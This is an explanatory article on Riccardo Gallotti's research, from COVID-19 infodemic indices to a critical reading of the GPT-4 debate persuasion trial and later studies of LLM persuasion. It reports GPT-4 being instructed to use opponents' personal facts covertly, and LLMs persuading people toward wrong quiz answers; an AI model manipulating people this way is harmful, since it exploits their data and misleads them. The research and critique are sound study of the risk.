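# Riccardo Gallotti on the persuasive power of GPT-4 in debates

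## Who is Riccardo Gallotti, and how did he come to study AI persuasion?

Riccardo Gallotti is an Italian physicist who heads the Complex Human Behaviour Lab at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research centre in Trento. In 2025 he, Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West published a randomised trial in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In the trial, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it was given a few personal facts about its opponents. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

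Gallotti studied human movement and networks before he studied persuasion. According to his CV, published by Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), he did his doctorate in physics at Bologna between 2010 and 2013 on statistical models of human movement, built from the GPS tracks of private cars. He then worked at the CEA research centre in Saclay, near Paris, on the mathematics of multilayer networks (a city's overlapping bus, metro and rail lines form one), and in Palma de Mallorca on how air traffic connects with urban transit. He joined FBK in October 2018 and has run the lab since January 2022. He has also published on how ants move and on who nominates whom for Nobel prizes.

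Gallotti's studies share a method from physics. A physicist studying a gas describes how the speeds of very many molecules are distributed, without trying to predict where any one molecule will go, and gets useful laws from that. Gallotti treated drivers this way, and the same method works on people who post links. A researcher can say something reliable about a country without knowing why a given person posted a given link, but the method leaves out whatever goes on inside that person's head.

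### The infodemic studies

Gallotti began studying false information in 2020. According to a 2023 interview published by Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), *L'Intelligenza artificiale aiuterà nel combattere le fake news*, Manlio De Domenico, a physicist then at FBK, had the idea of tracking what people said online about a virus that hardly anyone yet cared about, and brought Gallotti in. The project became the Covid-19 Infodemics Observatory, which the World Health Organization financed in the second half of 2020. An infodemic is a flood of reliable and unreliable information that accompanies an epidemic and makes trustworthy sources hard to find.

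In the same interview, Gallotti objects to the term "fake news". He prefers to separate misinformation, which is false or misleading content that people spread without intent to deceive, from disinformation, which people spread to manipulate. The observatory's measurements combine the two because one can rarely tell intent from a link on Twitter.

Gallotti, Valle and colleagues collected more than 112 million tweets for the observatory's main paper, *Assessing the risks of 'infodemics' in response to COVID-19 epidemics* (2020). The tweets, from 22 January to 10 March 2020, contained words such as "coronavirus" or "covid19". The team could assign about half of them to a country, mostly from the location that users type into their profiles.

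The tweets came in 64 languages, too many for anyone to check claim by claim, so the team rated websites instead. It merged several public lists of news sites into one database of 3,892 web domains. It counted scientific sites and mainstream media as reliable, and satire, clickbait, partisan political sites, hoaxes and conspiracy sites as unreliable. Where two lists labeled a site differently, the team kept the harsher label. Each tweet got the label of the site it linked to.

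This is a sensible but crude shortcut. It counts an accurate story on a partisan site as unreliable and a false one in a national newspaper as reliable. It also leaves out any rumour that someone types without a link.

From these labels the team computed its Infodemic Risk Index. Let $E_U$ be the exposure to unreliable news: take every tweet that links to an unreliable site and add up the follower counts of the accounts that posted them. Let $E_R$ be the same sum for reliable sites. The index is

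$$IRI = \frac{E_U}{E_U + E_R}$$

and runs from 0 (all potential exposure goes to reliable sites) to 1 (all of it goes to unreliable ones).

In an invented example, people in a very small country post four links in one day. Anna, who has 600 followers, and Carlo, who has 100, each post one link to a newspaper. Bruno, who has 150 followers, posts two links to a conspiracy site. Then $E_U = 2 \times 150 = 300$, $E_R = 600 + 100 = 700$, and the index is 0.3, although half of the tweets point to an unreliable site. If a television presenter with 9,000 followers then posts one newspaper link, $E_R$ rises to 9,700 and the index falls to 0.03, even though $E_U$ is unchanged. The index is very sensitive to what a few large accounts do, which is reasonable for a measure of reach, but it means the index can change a lot when the number of unreliable links hasn't.

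An obvious objection is that most followers never see a given tweet. The reply is the best example of what Gallotti's training brings to the study of behaviour. Suppose that only a fraction $\alpha$ of followers see each post. Nobody outside Twitter knows $\alpha$. But it multiplies the top and the bottom of the ratio alike:

$$\frac{\alpha \cdot 300}{\alpha \cdot 300 + \alpha \cdot 700} = 0.3$$

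and so it cancels. If $\alpha$ differs from user to user, the team replaces the individual values with their average, a move that physicists call a mean-field approximation, and the average cancels in the same way.

This only works if the fraction of followers who see a post doesn't depend on the kind of news. If Bruno's followers saw 20% of his posts while everyone else's followers saw 10%, the true figure for the first version of the invented country would be $60/(60+70)$, or about 0.46. Gallotti and colleagues therefore computed a second index from retweets, replies and quotes, which show that someone saw the post, and compared the two across countries. Among countries with at least 1,000 tweets, one index accounted for 61% of the variation in the other; among all countries, it accounted for 39%. The team called the two indices highly similar, which seems a little generous, but they agree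 well enough to rule out the idea that follower counts are unrelated to attention.

The index averaged 0.28 on days before a country had confirmed any case, then dropped when the first case came and again at around ten cases. De Domenico told Lupi (2020), in *The infodemic wave was faster than the epidemic wave*, that in Italy it fell from 30% to 5% in a short time. He said the team had measured the phenomenon but that the explanation "can only be assumed". He guessed that people became more careful once the danger was close. The United States showed no such drop in those weeks, though its epidemic was at an earlier stage.

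For Italy, the team followed the same accounts before and after 21 February 2020, the date of the first officially registered domestic infection. Of 1,123 users who had shared only unreliable news before that date, 214 shared only reliable news afterwards, 296 shared both kinds, 180 still shared only unreliable news and 433 stopped posting. Switching in the other direction was less common, with 86 of 3,153 users going from only reliable to only unreliable news. The largest group was the 12,664 people who had not posted any rated links before, 80% of whom shared only reliable news. Some Italians therefore changed what they shared, but much of the shift came from people who had newly joined the conversation.

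The pattern weakened when the researchers followed it for longer. *The link between reported cases of COVID-19 and the Infodemic Risk Index* (Pilati, Gallotti and Sacco, 2023) used 640 million tweets from the whole of 2020. It measured the link by rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the countries with the most cases have the lowest index) to 1 (the countries with the most cases have the highest). The 2020 paper had reported a correlation of −0.42 for the first weeks, though the follow-up gives the same figure as −0.33. For the full year it was −0.16. The correlation was still clearly negative in Europe (−0.50) but positive in South America (+0.46), where there are so few countries that the result could be chance.

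Pilati and colleagues also suggest that unreliable news fell because Twitter moderated posts about the virus more strictly after the first wave. If they are right, part of the improvement came from the company removing posts and is little evidence of what users had learned.

### Who spreads unreliable news

A country's index doesn't show whether many people post a little unreliable news or a few post a lot. Castioni, Andrighetto, Gallotti and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *The voice of few, the opinions of many*, using 7.7 million retweets by 1.6 million American accounts between January and May 2020. They divided the accounts that spread fake content into "creators", whose retweeted content was at least 20% fake, and "consumers", the rest. Creators made up 14% of the spreaders, almost 15,000 accounts, and originated 82% of the fake content. The concentration is large, though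 the exact split depends on the choice of a 20% threshold.

Castioni and colleagues suspect that this produces an illusion of majority. Users rarely retweeted the same account twice, so they were unlikely to notice that the messages came from a small, active group. They might then mistake that group's view for the majority's and pass it on because it seemed normal. The explanation is plausible, and the paper presents it as exploratory. The data show that the conditions for such an illusion existed, but they don't measure what anyone thought the majority believed.

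A more recent study looks at the variety of news that a country shares. Gallotti had used entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread, to describe people's movements as early as 2013. Bertani, Cortese and colleagues (2026), in *Socioeconomic Determinants of the COVID-19 Infodemics*, a paper he co-wrote, apply it to links from 37 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. If $p_j$ is the share of links that go to website $j$, the entropy is

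$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

In another invented example, a country that divides its links equally among four sites scores 2, and a country that sends 97% of them to one site and 1% to each of the others scores about 0.24. Countries with more varied news diets tended to have lower infodemic risk. Bertani and colleagues call variety a "protective factor", but that term is too strong for a comparison of 37 countries, since countries with a varied press also differ from the others in many other ways.

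### AI4TRUST

When ChatGPT made LLMs famous, Gallotti was about to start AI4TRUST, a project to use AI against false information. He coordinated its 17 organisations from 11 countries, which included universities, newsrooms and fact-checkers. The EU gave it about €5.95 million, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *AI4TRUST*, and it ran from January 2023 to the end of February 2026 (March, according to his CV). In *Connected Horizon Europe Projects*, EDMO, the European observatory for digital media, lists the earlier COVID-19 observatory among the tools the project built on.

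The project concentrated on climate change, public health and migration, three global subjects that attract a lot of disinformation. In the 2023 interview, Gallotti described the AI as a filter that collects posts by keyword and from particular users and groups, identifies themes that are gaining popularity, and passes them to professionals, who make the final decision. He said such a filter could be trained on a thousand stories that experts judged false and a thousand that they judged true, with experts then continuing to correct its answers on new stories. Docter-Loeb (2026), in *An arms race over disinformation*, describes the finished system similarly. It flags posts with a high risk of being fake, fact-checkers review them, and their verdicts are fed back into the system.

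Getting data was one of the hard parts. The infodemic studies had relied on free access to Twitter, which the company, now X, ended. The consortium then applied under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that obliges large platforms to open data to researchers who study "systemic risks". X refused in April 2024, saying the research wasn't solely for that purpose. Meta refused in December 2024 because it regarded a detection tool built on its data as a derivative work, which its terms forbid. Both dates come from Global Disinformation Index's *AI4TRUST* (2026). The organisation was a partner in the project and argues for stricter rules on platforms, so it isn't a neutral source, but CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, also records that both companies denied access.

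The project turned instead to Telegram, YouTube, Bluesky and online news, and by its last month had gathered more than a billion entries, about 700 million of them Bluesky messages. A warning system combined the output of six AI tools to assign each item a risk category, and showed which features had influenced it most.

The tools varied widely in accuracy. One that detects 39 signs of manipulation in text, in eight languages, reached an F1 score of about 56%. (F1 combines the share of flagged signs that are correct with the share of real signs that the tool finds; a perfect score is 100%.) The detectors of faked audio had an error rate of 0.78% on a standard test set. These results aren't directly comparable, because telling 39 signs apart is harder than deciding whether a recording is fake. Still, they fit what Gallotti said in 2023, that AI recognises a faked video or recording more easily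 than a false written story.

CORDIS reports that 206 people tested the platform over three rounds and that it had "progressed toward an MVP" (a minimum viable product, the simplest version that real users can work with), so it's fair to call it a tested prototype. The Commission had not yet done its final review in February 2026, according to Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *AI4TRUST in Brussels* (2026).

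### From what circulates to what persuades

In the 2023 interview, Gallotti also said that AI can write false stories in the language most likely to get through to particular social groups. This is close to microtargeting, which means using data about an individual or a small group to tailor a persuasive message to them. The infodemic studies could not test this claim about persuasion.

The index measures how many followers a link might reach. In the invented country, Bruno's two links count for 300 whether his followers believed them, laughed at them or scrolled past. Retweets are only slightly better evidence of persuasion, because people also share things they already believed. *Modeling infodemics on a global scale* cites experimental and real-world evidence that the COVID-19 infodemic led people to treat themselves with supposed cures and made them less willing to accept vaccines, but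 that evidence comes from other kinds of data. To learn whether a message changes minds, researchers have to ask people what they think, show the message to a randomly chosen group of them, and then ask everyone again.

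## What did the debate trial test, and what did it find?

The trial used this before-and-after method, with a live debate instead of a single message. The paper's first and corresponding author is Francesco Salvi. According to his website, Salvi earned his master's degree at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, where he worked with Robert West. He was also a visiting fellow at FBK and is now a doctoral student at Princeton under Manoel Horta Ribeiro.

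*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) credits all four authors with designing the research and writing the paper. Salvi built the debate platform, collected the data, and analyzed it with Horta Ribeiro. FBK's repository lists Gallotti's role as supervision. It is more accurate to call the experiment Salvi's than Gallotti's, though Gallotti helped design and supervise it.

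### One debate

The participants were adults in the United States who signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They earned about $3.15 for a session that typically lasted 16 minutes.

Participants first fill in a short survey about their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the platform randomly assigns each participant who has finished the survey an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4, as well as a topic and a side. For example, a participant might be asked to argue that students should have to wear school uniforms.

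Before learning which side to argue, each participant has a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then have four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent's opening, and three to write a conclusion. Afterwards they rate their agreement again and guess whether their opponent was a human or an AI, and the platform tells them the answer.

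In the conditions with personalisation, the opponent also sees the six facts about Laura. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, includes the instructions to GPT-4. The researchers marked political orientation as "important!" and told GPT-4 to use the facts "astutely" but never to mention them. With or without the facts, GPT-4 had to keep each contribution to one or two sentences.

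The team threw out 20 debates in which a human had clearly used an LLM or copied text, and 13 with empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers. New participants replaced the people in those debates.

### Twelve conditions and thirty topics

The trial used a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Participants debated either a human or GPT-4, with or without personal data, on topics of low, medium or high opinion strength. Each of the 12 conditions had 50 debates, for a total of 600. Half the debates were between two people and half were between one person and GPT-4, so there were 900 participants. The team compared every other condition with the Human–Human baseline, in which two people debated without personal data.

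To choose the topics, the team asked 60 Americans to rate a pool of 60 propositions. It dropped the ten on which people agreed most and then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. It sorted the remaining 30 by opinion strength, which measures how far the ratings lay from neutral. If $N$ people rate a topic and person $i$ gives it $A_i$, its strength is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |3 - A_i|$$

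A topic that everyone rates 3 has a strength of 0, and one that half of people rate 1 and the other half rate 5 has a strength of 2.

The resulting groups are a little odd. Abortion and the death penalty were among the low-strength topics, while school uniforms and the value of arts education were high-strength. The ten medium topics all scored between 1 and 1.125, so replacing a few raters could easily have moved some of them to another group. Salvi and colleagues also found in their working paper that the groups matched the strength of the participants' own opinions very poorly.

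The design changed during the study. In December 2023, before collecting data, the team preregistered a plan with nine conditions. If resources allowed, it would also run debates in which a human received personal data. When the working paper came out in March 2024, the team had 820 participants and had finished 110 of the 150 optional debates. It later completed the rest and described the whole study as a 12-condition design. The main result changed little, from +81.7% in the working paper to +81.2% in the article.

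### How the team measured persuasion

Laura argues for uniforms and her opponent argues against them, so if her agreement falls, her opponent has persuaded her. For a participant who argues against uniforms, a rise in agreement means the opponent has succeeded. To put everyone on one scale, the team subtracted the ratings of people on Laura's side from 6, so a drop in her agreement from 4 to 3 becomes a rise from 2 to 3. The team left the other side's ratings unchanged. A rise in the adjusted score, $\tilde{A}$, therefore always means movement towards the opponent.

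The platform assigned sides without regard to people's opinions, so a shift "towards the opponent" can also be a shift back towards what someone already thought. If Laura privately dislikes uniforms and rates them 2, her flipped score is already 4 before the debate.

The main analysis compares odds. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For each cut-off $a$ from 1 to 4, the statistical model describes the odds that a participant finishes above it:

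$$\log \frac{P(\tilde{A}_{post} > a)}{P(\tilde{A}_{post} \le a)} = c_a + \beta$$

The term $c_a$ depends on the cut-off and on the participant's opinion before the debate. The term $\beta$ is the effect of the condition and is zero for the Human–Human baseline. A condition thus multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$ at every cut-off. The model doesn't have to assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

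### Results against human debaters

Salvi and colleagues report these changes in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent, relative to the Human–Human baseline:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

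P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally persuasive. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only GPT-4 with personal data did better than the baseline. Its interval is wide, so the trial provides much stronger evidence that there was an advantage than of how large it was.

The other two rows are inconclusive. The interval for GPT-4 without personal data includes both a modest disadvantage and an advantage of 77%, so the article's description of it as "on par" with humans is too strong. The human opponents were ordinary participants, not trained debaters. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later tested AI against much more skilled people.

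The 81.2% is an increase in odds, and the relative increase in probability is smaller. Suppose that 30% of people who debate a human finish with a score of 4 or 5, on their opponent's side. Their odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.78, which is a probability of 0.78/1.78, or about 44%. That is 14 percentage points higher, a relative increase of a little under half. A 60% chance would rise to 73%, a relative increase of only about a fifth. The University of Groningen's *The persuasion engine* mistook the working paper's figure for an increase in probability when it described participants as "81.7% more likely" to move towards the AI's position.

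The trial's best-known number, 64.4%, comes from the same odds. Keep the example, and pair each of 1,000 people who debated personalised GPT-4 with someone who debated a human and started from the same opinion. On average:

- in 306 pairs, only the person who debated GPT-4 finishes on the opponent's side (0.437 × 0.70);
- in 169 pairs, only the person who debated a human does (0.563 × 0.30);
- in the other 525 pairs, both do or neither does.

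Leave out the 525 ties, and GPT-4 was more persuasive in 306 of 475 pairs, or 64.4%. The starting probability cancels, which is why one can get the figure straight from the odds:

$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = 0.644$$

This shortcut is exact for two possible outcomes but gives a slightly high figure for five. If people who debated humans were spread evenly over the five scores, the same odds would give about 62%.

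So 64.4% isn't the share of debates that GPT-4 won. GPT-4 and a human never competed to persuade the same participant, and in the example GPT-4 comes out ahead in only 31% of all pairs. Gallotti included the condition about ties when he gave the figure in FBK's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?* (2025). The publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, dropped the condition and described GPT-4 as "64.4% more persuasive than human opponents", a different and incorrect claim. Salvi also dropped the condition, shortening the figure to "about 64% of the time" when he spoke to Dolan (2025) for *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"*.

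### Did the personal data make the difference?

GPT-4 beat humans with the data and didn't clearly beat them without it, but this doesn't show that the data helped. One estimate can fall just inside the threshold for statistical significance and another just outside it, even when the two are too close to tell apart. Testing whether the data helped requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it.

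Because of a calculation error, the working paper and the article as first published both gave P = 0.04 for that comparison, which counts as significant. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, puts the difference at +48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and P = 0.07. The authors withdrew the statement that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed plain GPT-4, and now urge caution in attributing the advantage to personalisation alone.

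The correction doesn't affect the comparison with human debaters, but it changes what can be concluded about the personal facts GPT-4 was given. The trial shows that GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent was more persuasive than ordinary people without them. It doesn't establish that the facts contributed, though it gives some reason to think so, since the estimate of 48.7% is sizeable and the interval only just includes zero. Salvi and colleagues plausibly attribute the lack of significance to the small number of people in each condition, but a larger trial could also find a much smaller effect.

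The corrected article still states that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. Having this information multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.49 and the human debaters' odds by 0.84, so the estimates point that way. But neither effect is distinguishable from no effect, so the claim is weaker than its wording suggests.

### How far people moved

The team also ran an analysis that treats the ratings as ordinary numbers, which is statistically cruder but much easier to picture. People who debated personalised GPT-4 ended up 0.36 points closer to their opponent's position on the five-point scale than people in the baseline did (95% interval 0.12 to 0.60).

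In the working paper, people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, and people who debated personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards it. More than half of the 0.36-point gap therefore comes from people moving away from human opponents. An average shift of 0.14 would result if one person in seven moved by one point and nobody else moved. Salvi called the result "a landslide" in his interview with Dolan, which is hard to reconcile with a shift of that size.

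Participants moved towards their assigned side in every condition except personalised GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the format is partly responsible, because participants wrote their own arguments before reading their opponent's and may have persuaded themselves. If so, personalised GPT-4 was partly overcoming an effect of the debate format. People who read a post online don't first write a case against it, so a persuader there may have less resistance to overcome.

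### Topics and writing style

On low- and medium-strength topics, personalised GPT-4 again did significantly better than the baseline. On high-strength topics its advantage was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1% (P = 0.14). This result is poor evidence for Dolan's reading that people with strong views are harder to sway, though that may well be true. The estimate isn't far below the overall 81.2%, and the interval covers everything from a slight disadvantage to a tripling of the odds. The topics were also grouped by other people's ratings, which are a weak guide to how strongly the participants themselves felt.

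The article reports that the originally planned nine-condition analysis gave a significant effect "across all topic clusters" and calls this consistent with the main results, but the main analysis has P = 0.14 for one of the three clusters. The phrase may refer to the topics taken together. Either way, we can't tell from the trial whether GPT-4's advantage depends on the topic.

The team then compared the texts using software that counts types of words. GPT-4 wrote in a more logical and analytical style. Humans wrote longer texts that were easier to read, used "I" and "you" more, told more stories and appealed more often to what they had in common with their opponent. Some of these differences reflect the instructions, since the team had told GPT-4 to be brief and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first.

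Personal data made no visible difference to GPT-4's style, so Salvi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 chose different arguments for different people. Salvi gave Dolan the example of universal basic income, which GPT-4 presented to Republicans as good for growth and innovation and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. The example shows that GPT-4 adapted its arguments, but the corrected comparison leaves open whether that made them more persuasive.

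### Guessing the opponent

Participants who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI about 75% of the time. Those who debated a human guessed correctly 52% of the time, which is no better than chance.

People who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than people who believed they had debated a human. Their odds of higher agreement were 37.4% higher (95% interval 3.0% to 83.3%). This is only a correlation, and Salvi and colleagues suggest that the cause could run either way. People may find it easier to concede a point when no human is there to see them lose. Or they may read an unusually good argument, change their minds, and conclude that only an AI could have written it.

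When the team adjusted for these guesses, the advantage of personalised GPT-4 fell from 81.2% to 70.2% and remained significant. The authors conclude that people's beliefs about their opponent alone can't explain the result. That is probably right, but participants made their guesses after the debate. If being persuaded affects the guess, adjusting for it also removes some of the persuasion the team wanted to measure.

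## How well has the result held up?

The trial's headline figure, an 81.2% increase in odds, combines the claim that an LLM can out-persuade people with the claim that personal data gives it that advantage. Later studies have considerably strengthened the first claim and weakened the second.

### Objections to the trial

Some participants had to defend a view they didn't hold. If they argued half-heartedly, GPT-4 had weaker competition than it would have from people arguing for what they believe.

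Salvi and colleagues checked this in two ways. They added opponents' prior opinions to the statistical model and found no significant effect (P = 0.22). They also reran the analysis using only opponents who had argued for the side they already favoured. The advantage of personalised GPT-4 was then +122.8%, higher than in the full data, but with an interval from +6.2% to +367.3%. This is some evidence that insincerity doesn't explain the whole advantage, but the interval is far too wide to show how large the advantage is. Salvi and colleagues say the result suggests that people can defend an assigned position "with great credibility", which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

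Participants also had little time, and those who received facts about their opponent got no extra time to use them. Gallotti and his co-authors concede that this may have held people back, especially in that group. Humans with personal data may therefore have done poorly because they lacked time rather than because they couldn't tailor an argument.

Gallotti and his co-authors acknowledge that anonymous debates with a fixed script differ from ordinary online conversation, and they call the trial a proof of concept. Participants knew they were in an experiment and were recruited through Prolific, whose workers differ from the wider US population. The researchers recommend tests against competitive debaters and political campaigners.

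Some outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025) raised other points. David Losada, a computer scientist, doubted that a real persuader could easily learn someone's ethnicity or political affiliation, and wanted tests in other languages and countries. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, of Toulouse Business School, expected the result to carry over to Spain because Spaniards are also online and increasingly polarised, though this is an argument by analogy. Josep Curto, of the Open University of Catalonia, asked what happens when the LLM itself collects the information about the user, which he considers the usual situation.

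The trial also had no comparison group that skipped the debate, so it can compare the effects of different opponents but can't show how much debating itself changes people's opinions. Participants gave their opinion only once after the debate, so the trial can't show how long any change lasted.

### Can an LLM out-persuade people?

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave human persuaders a financial incentive. (Other researchers often cite the paper under Philipp Schoenegger's name.) In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and earned money for correct ones. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human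 persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they promoted.

When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). These percentages include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% right, so they would have agreed with a truthful persuader about 70% of the time without any persuasion.

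Claude's lead began at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point per question, to roughly four by the tenth. A single debate can't reveal a decline like this. The lead also depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese LLM, the overall difference from humans was not significant, although DeepSeek did better than humans at promoting wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the first experiment.

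Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited people who persuade professionally or in competitions. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy positions, chatted by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, a comparison the 2025 trial lacked.

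| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance, and the AI they faced in that round still beat them by 4.1 points.

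The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and speed (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6). It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Much of its advantage over experts therefore seems to come from how much it can say.

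That can't explain the result of the 2025 trial, because GPT-4 had to keep to one or two sentences and the humans wrote more. The two results are still compatible, because in a rough comparison across the experiments, the slowed-down AI was about five points ahead of ordinary Prolific workers, the group GPT-4 debated.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more.

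Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. The conversations were all in text and between strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than any of these experts. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed the humans.

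AI did less well in a more formal contest. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) staged 100 Oxford-style debates between 20 experienced debaters and Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Llama won 51.2%, nearly a tie. But five independent raters judged each debate, and deciding who argued better is different from changing one's own mind. The raters generally scored Llama higher than the humans on clarity and confidence, but not on convincingness or evidence.

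Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined seven studies, including the GPT-4 trial, and found no overall difference between LLMs and humans. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of LLMs (P = 0.53), but results varied widely between studies. This average is a poor guide to newer systems because the search for studies ended in May 2025, five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven had participants read a single message instead of holding a conversation.

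Newer models seem to be more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. In one, participants either chatted with one of four LLMs from 2025 or watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The topic was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5. Earlier work had found no clear difference between an older Claude model and campaign advertising. But a conversation takes more time and attention than a short video, so some of the gap may come from the format.

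Together, these studies support the first claim far better than the 2025 trial does alone, at least for recent models in text conversations.

### Does personal data give it the edge?

The corrected estimate by Salvi and colleagues of what personal data added to GPT-4's odds, +48.7%, has a wide interval. Its width shows how large an effect the trial could have detected. On the logarithmic scale that the model uses, the standard error is

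$$\frac{\ln 2.276 - \ln 0.971}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.22$$

A study has an 80% chance of a significant result when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. In this trial that is 0.61, which corresponds to an odds ratio of $e^{0.61} \approx 1.84$. The trial was therefore likely to detect an effect of personal data only if the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 84% or more, which is slightly more than personalised GPT-4's entire estimated advantage over humans.

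Some researchers still read the trial as proof that personalisation works. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, refers to a consensus on the "decisive role of personalization" and attributes the 81.2% figure to personalisation. But that figure is GPT-4's advantage over human debaters, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using personal data. The 2026 paper's own experiment can't isolate it either, because every persuasive text in it was personalised.

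A much larger study did isolate the effect of personalisation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political positions. The team tested three kinds of personalisation. The simplest put the participant's initial rating of the position and their written reason for it in the model's instructions. The other two combined this information with nine demographic and political facts to train either the LLM itself or a second model that picked the most promising replies.

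On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). A conversation without it had an effect of 8.5 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about a twentieth. No method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

Other changes added five to eight times as much persuasive power as personalisation did. Telling the LLM to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it to be persuasive. Post-training, the further training that shapes how an already trained LLM behaves, could add more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a "reward model" to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This added 2.3 points for two open models.

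Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring, using GPT-4 as the debate trial did. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. Participants were assigned to a control or to one of four treatments: a generic message, a message tailored to them, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change. All four treatments shifted opinions, by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message was not significantly better than the generic one.

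This is weaker evidence against tailoring than it may seem, because the experiments could reliably detect only differences of two points or more, and two points is at least half of a message's whole effect. If tailoring made a message a fifth more persuasive, the experiments would probably not have detected it.

Some studies do find that personalisation helps. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to match readers' psychological profiles, on subjects from consumer products to politics. Across four studies with 1,788 people in total, these messages were significantly more influential than messages without personalisation. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies, while appeals personalised for the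 wrong kind of person did worst in both.

### Why the studies disagree

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. A small study can easily miss a gain of half a point, and when it finds a significant effect, the estimate is likely to be too large. The debate trial's +48.7% is compatible with the small gain in the UK experiments because the trial's interval includes very small effects.

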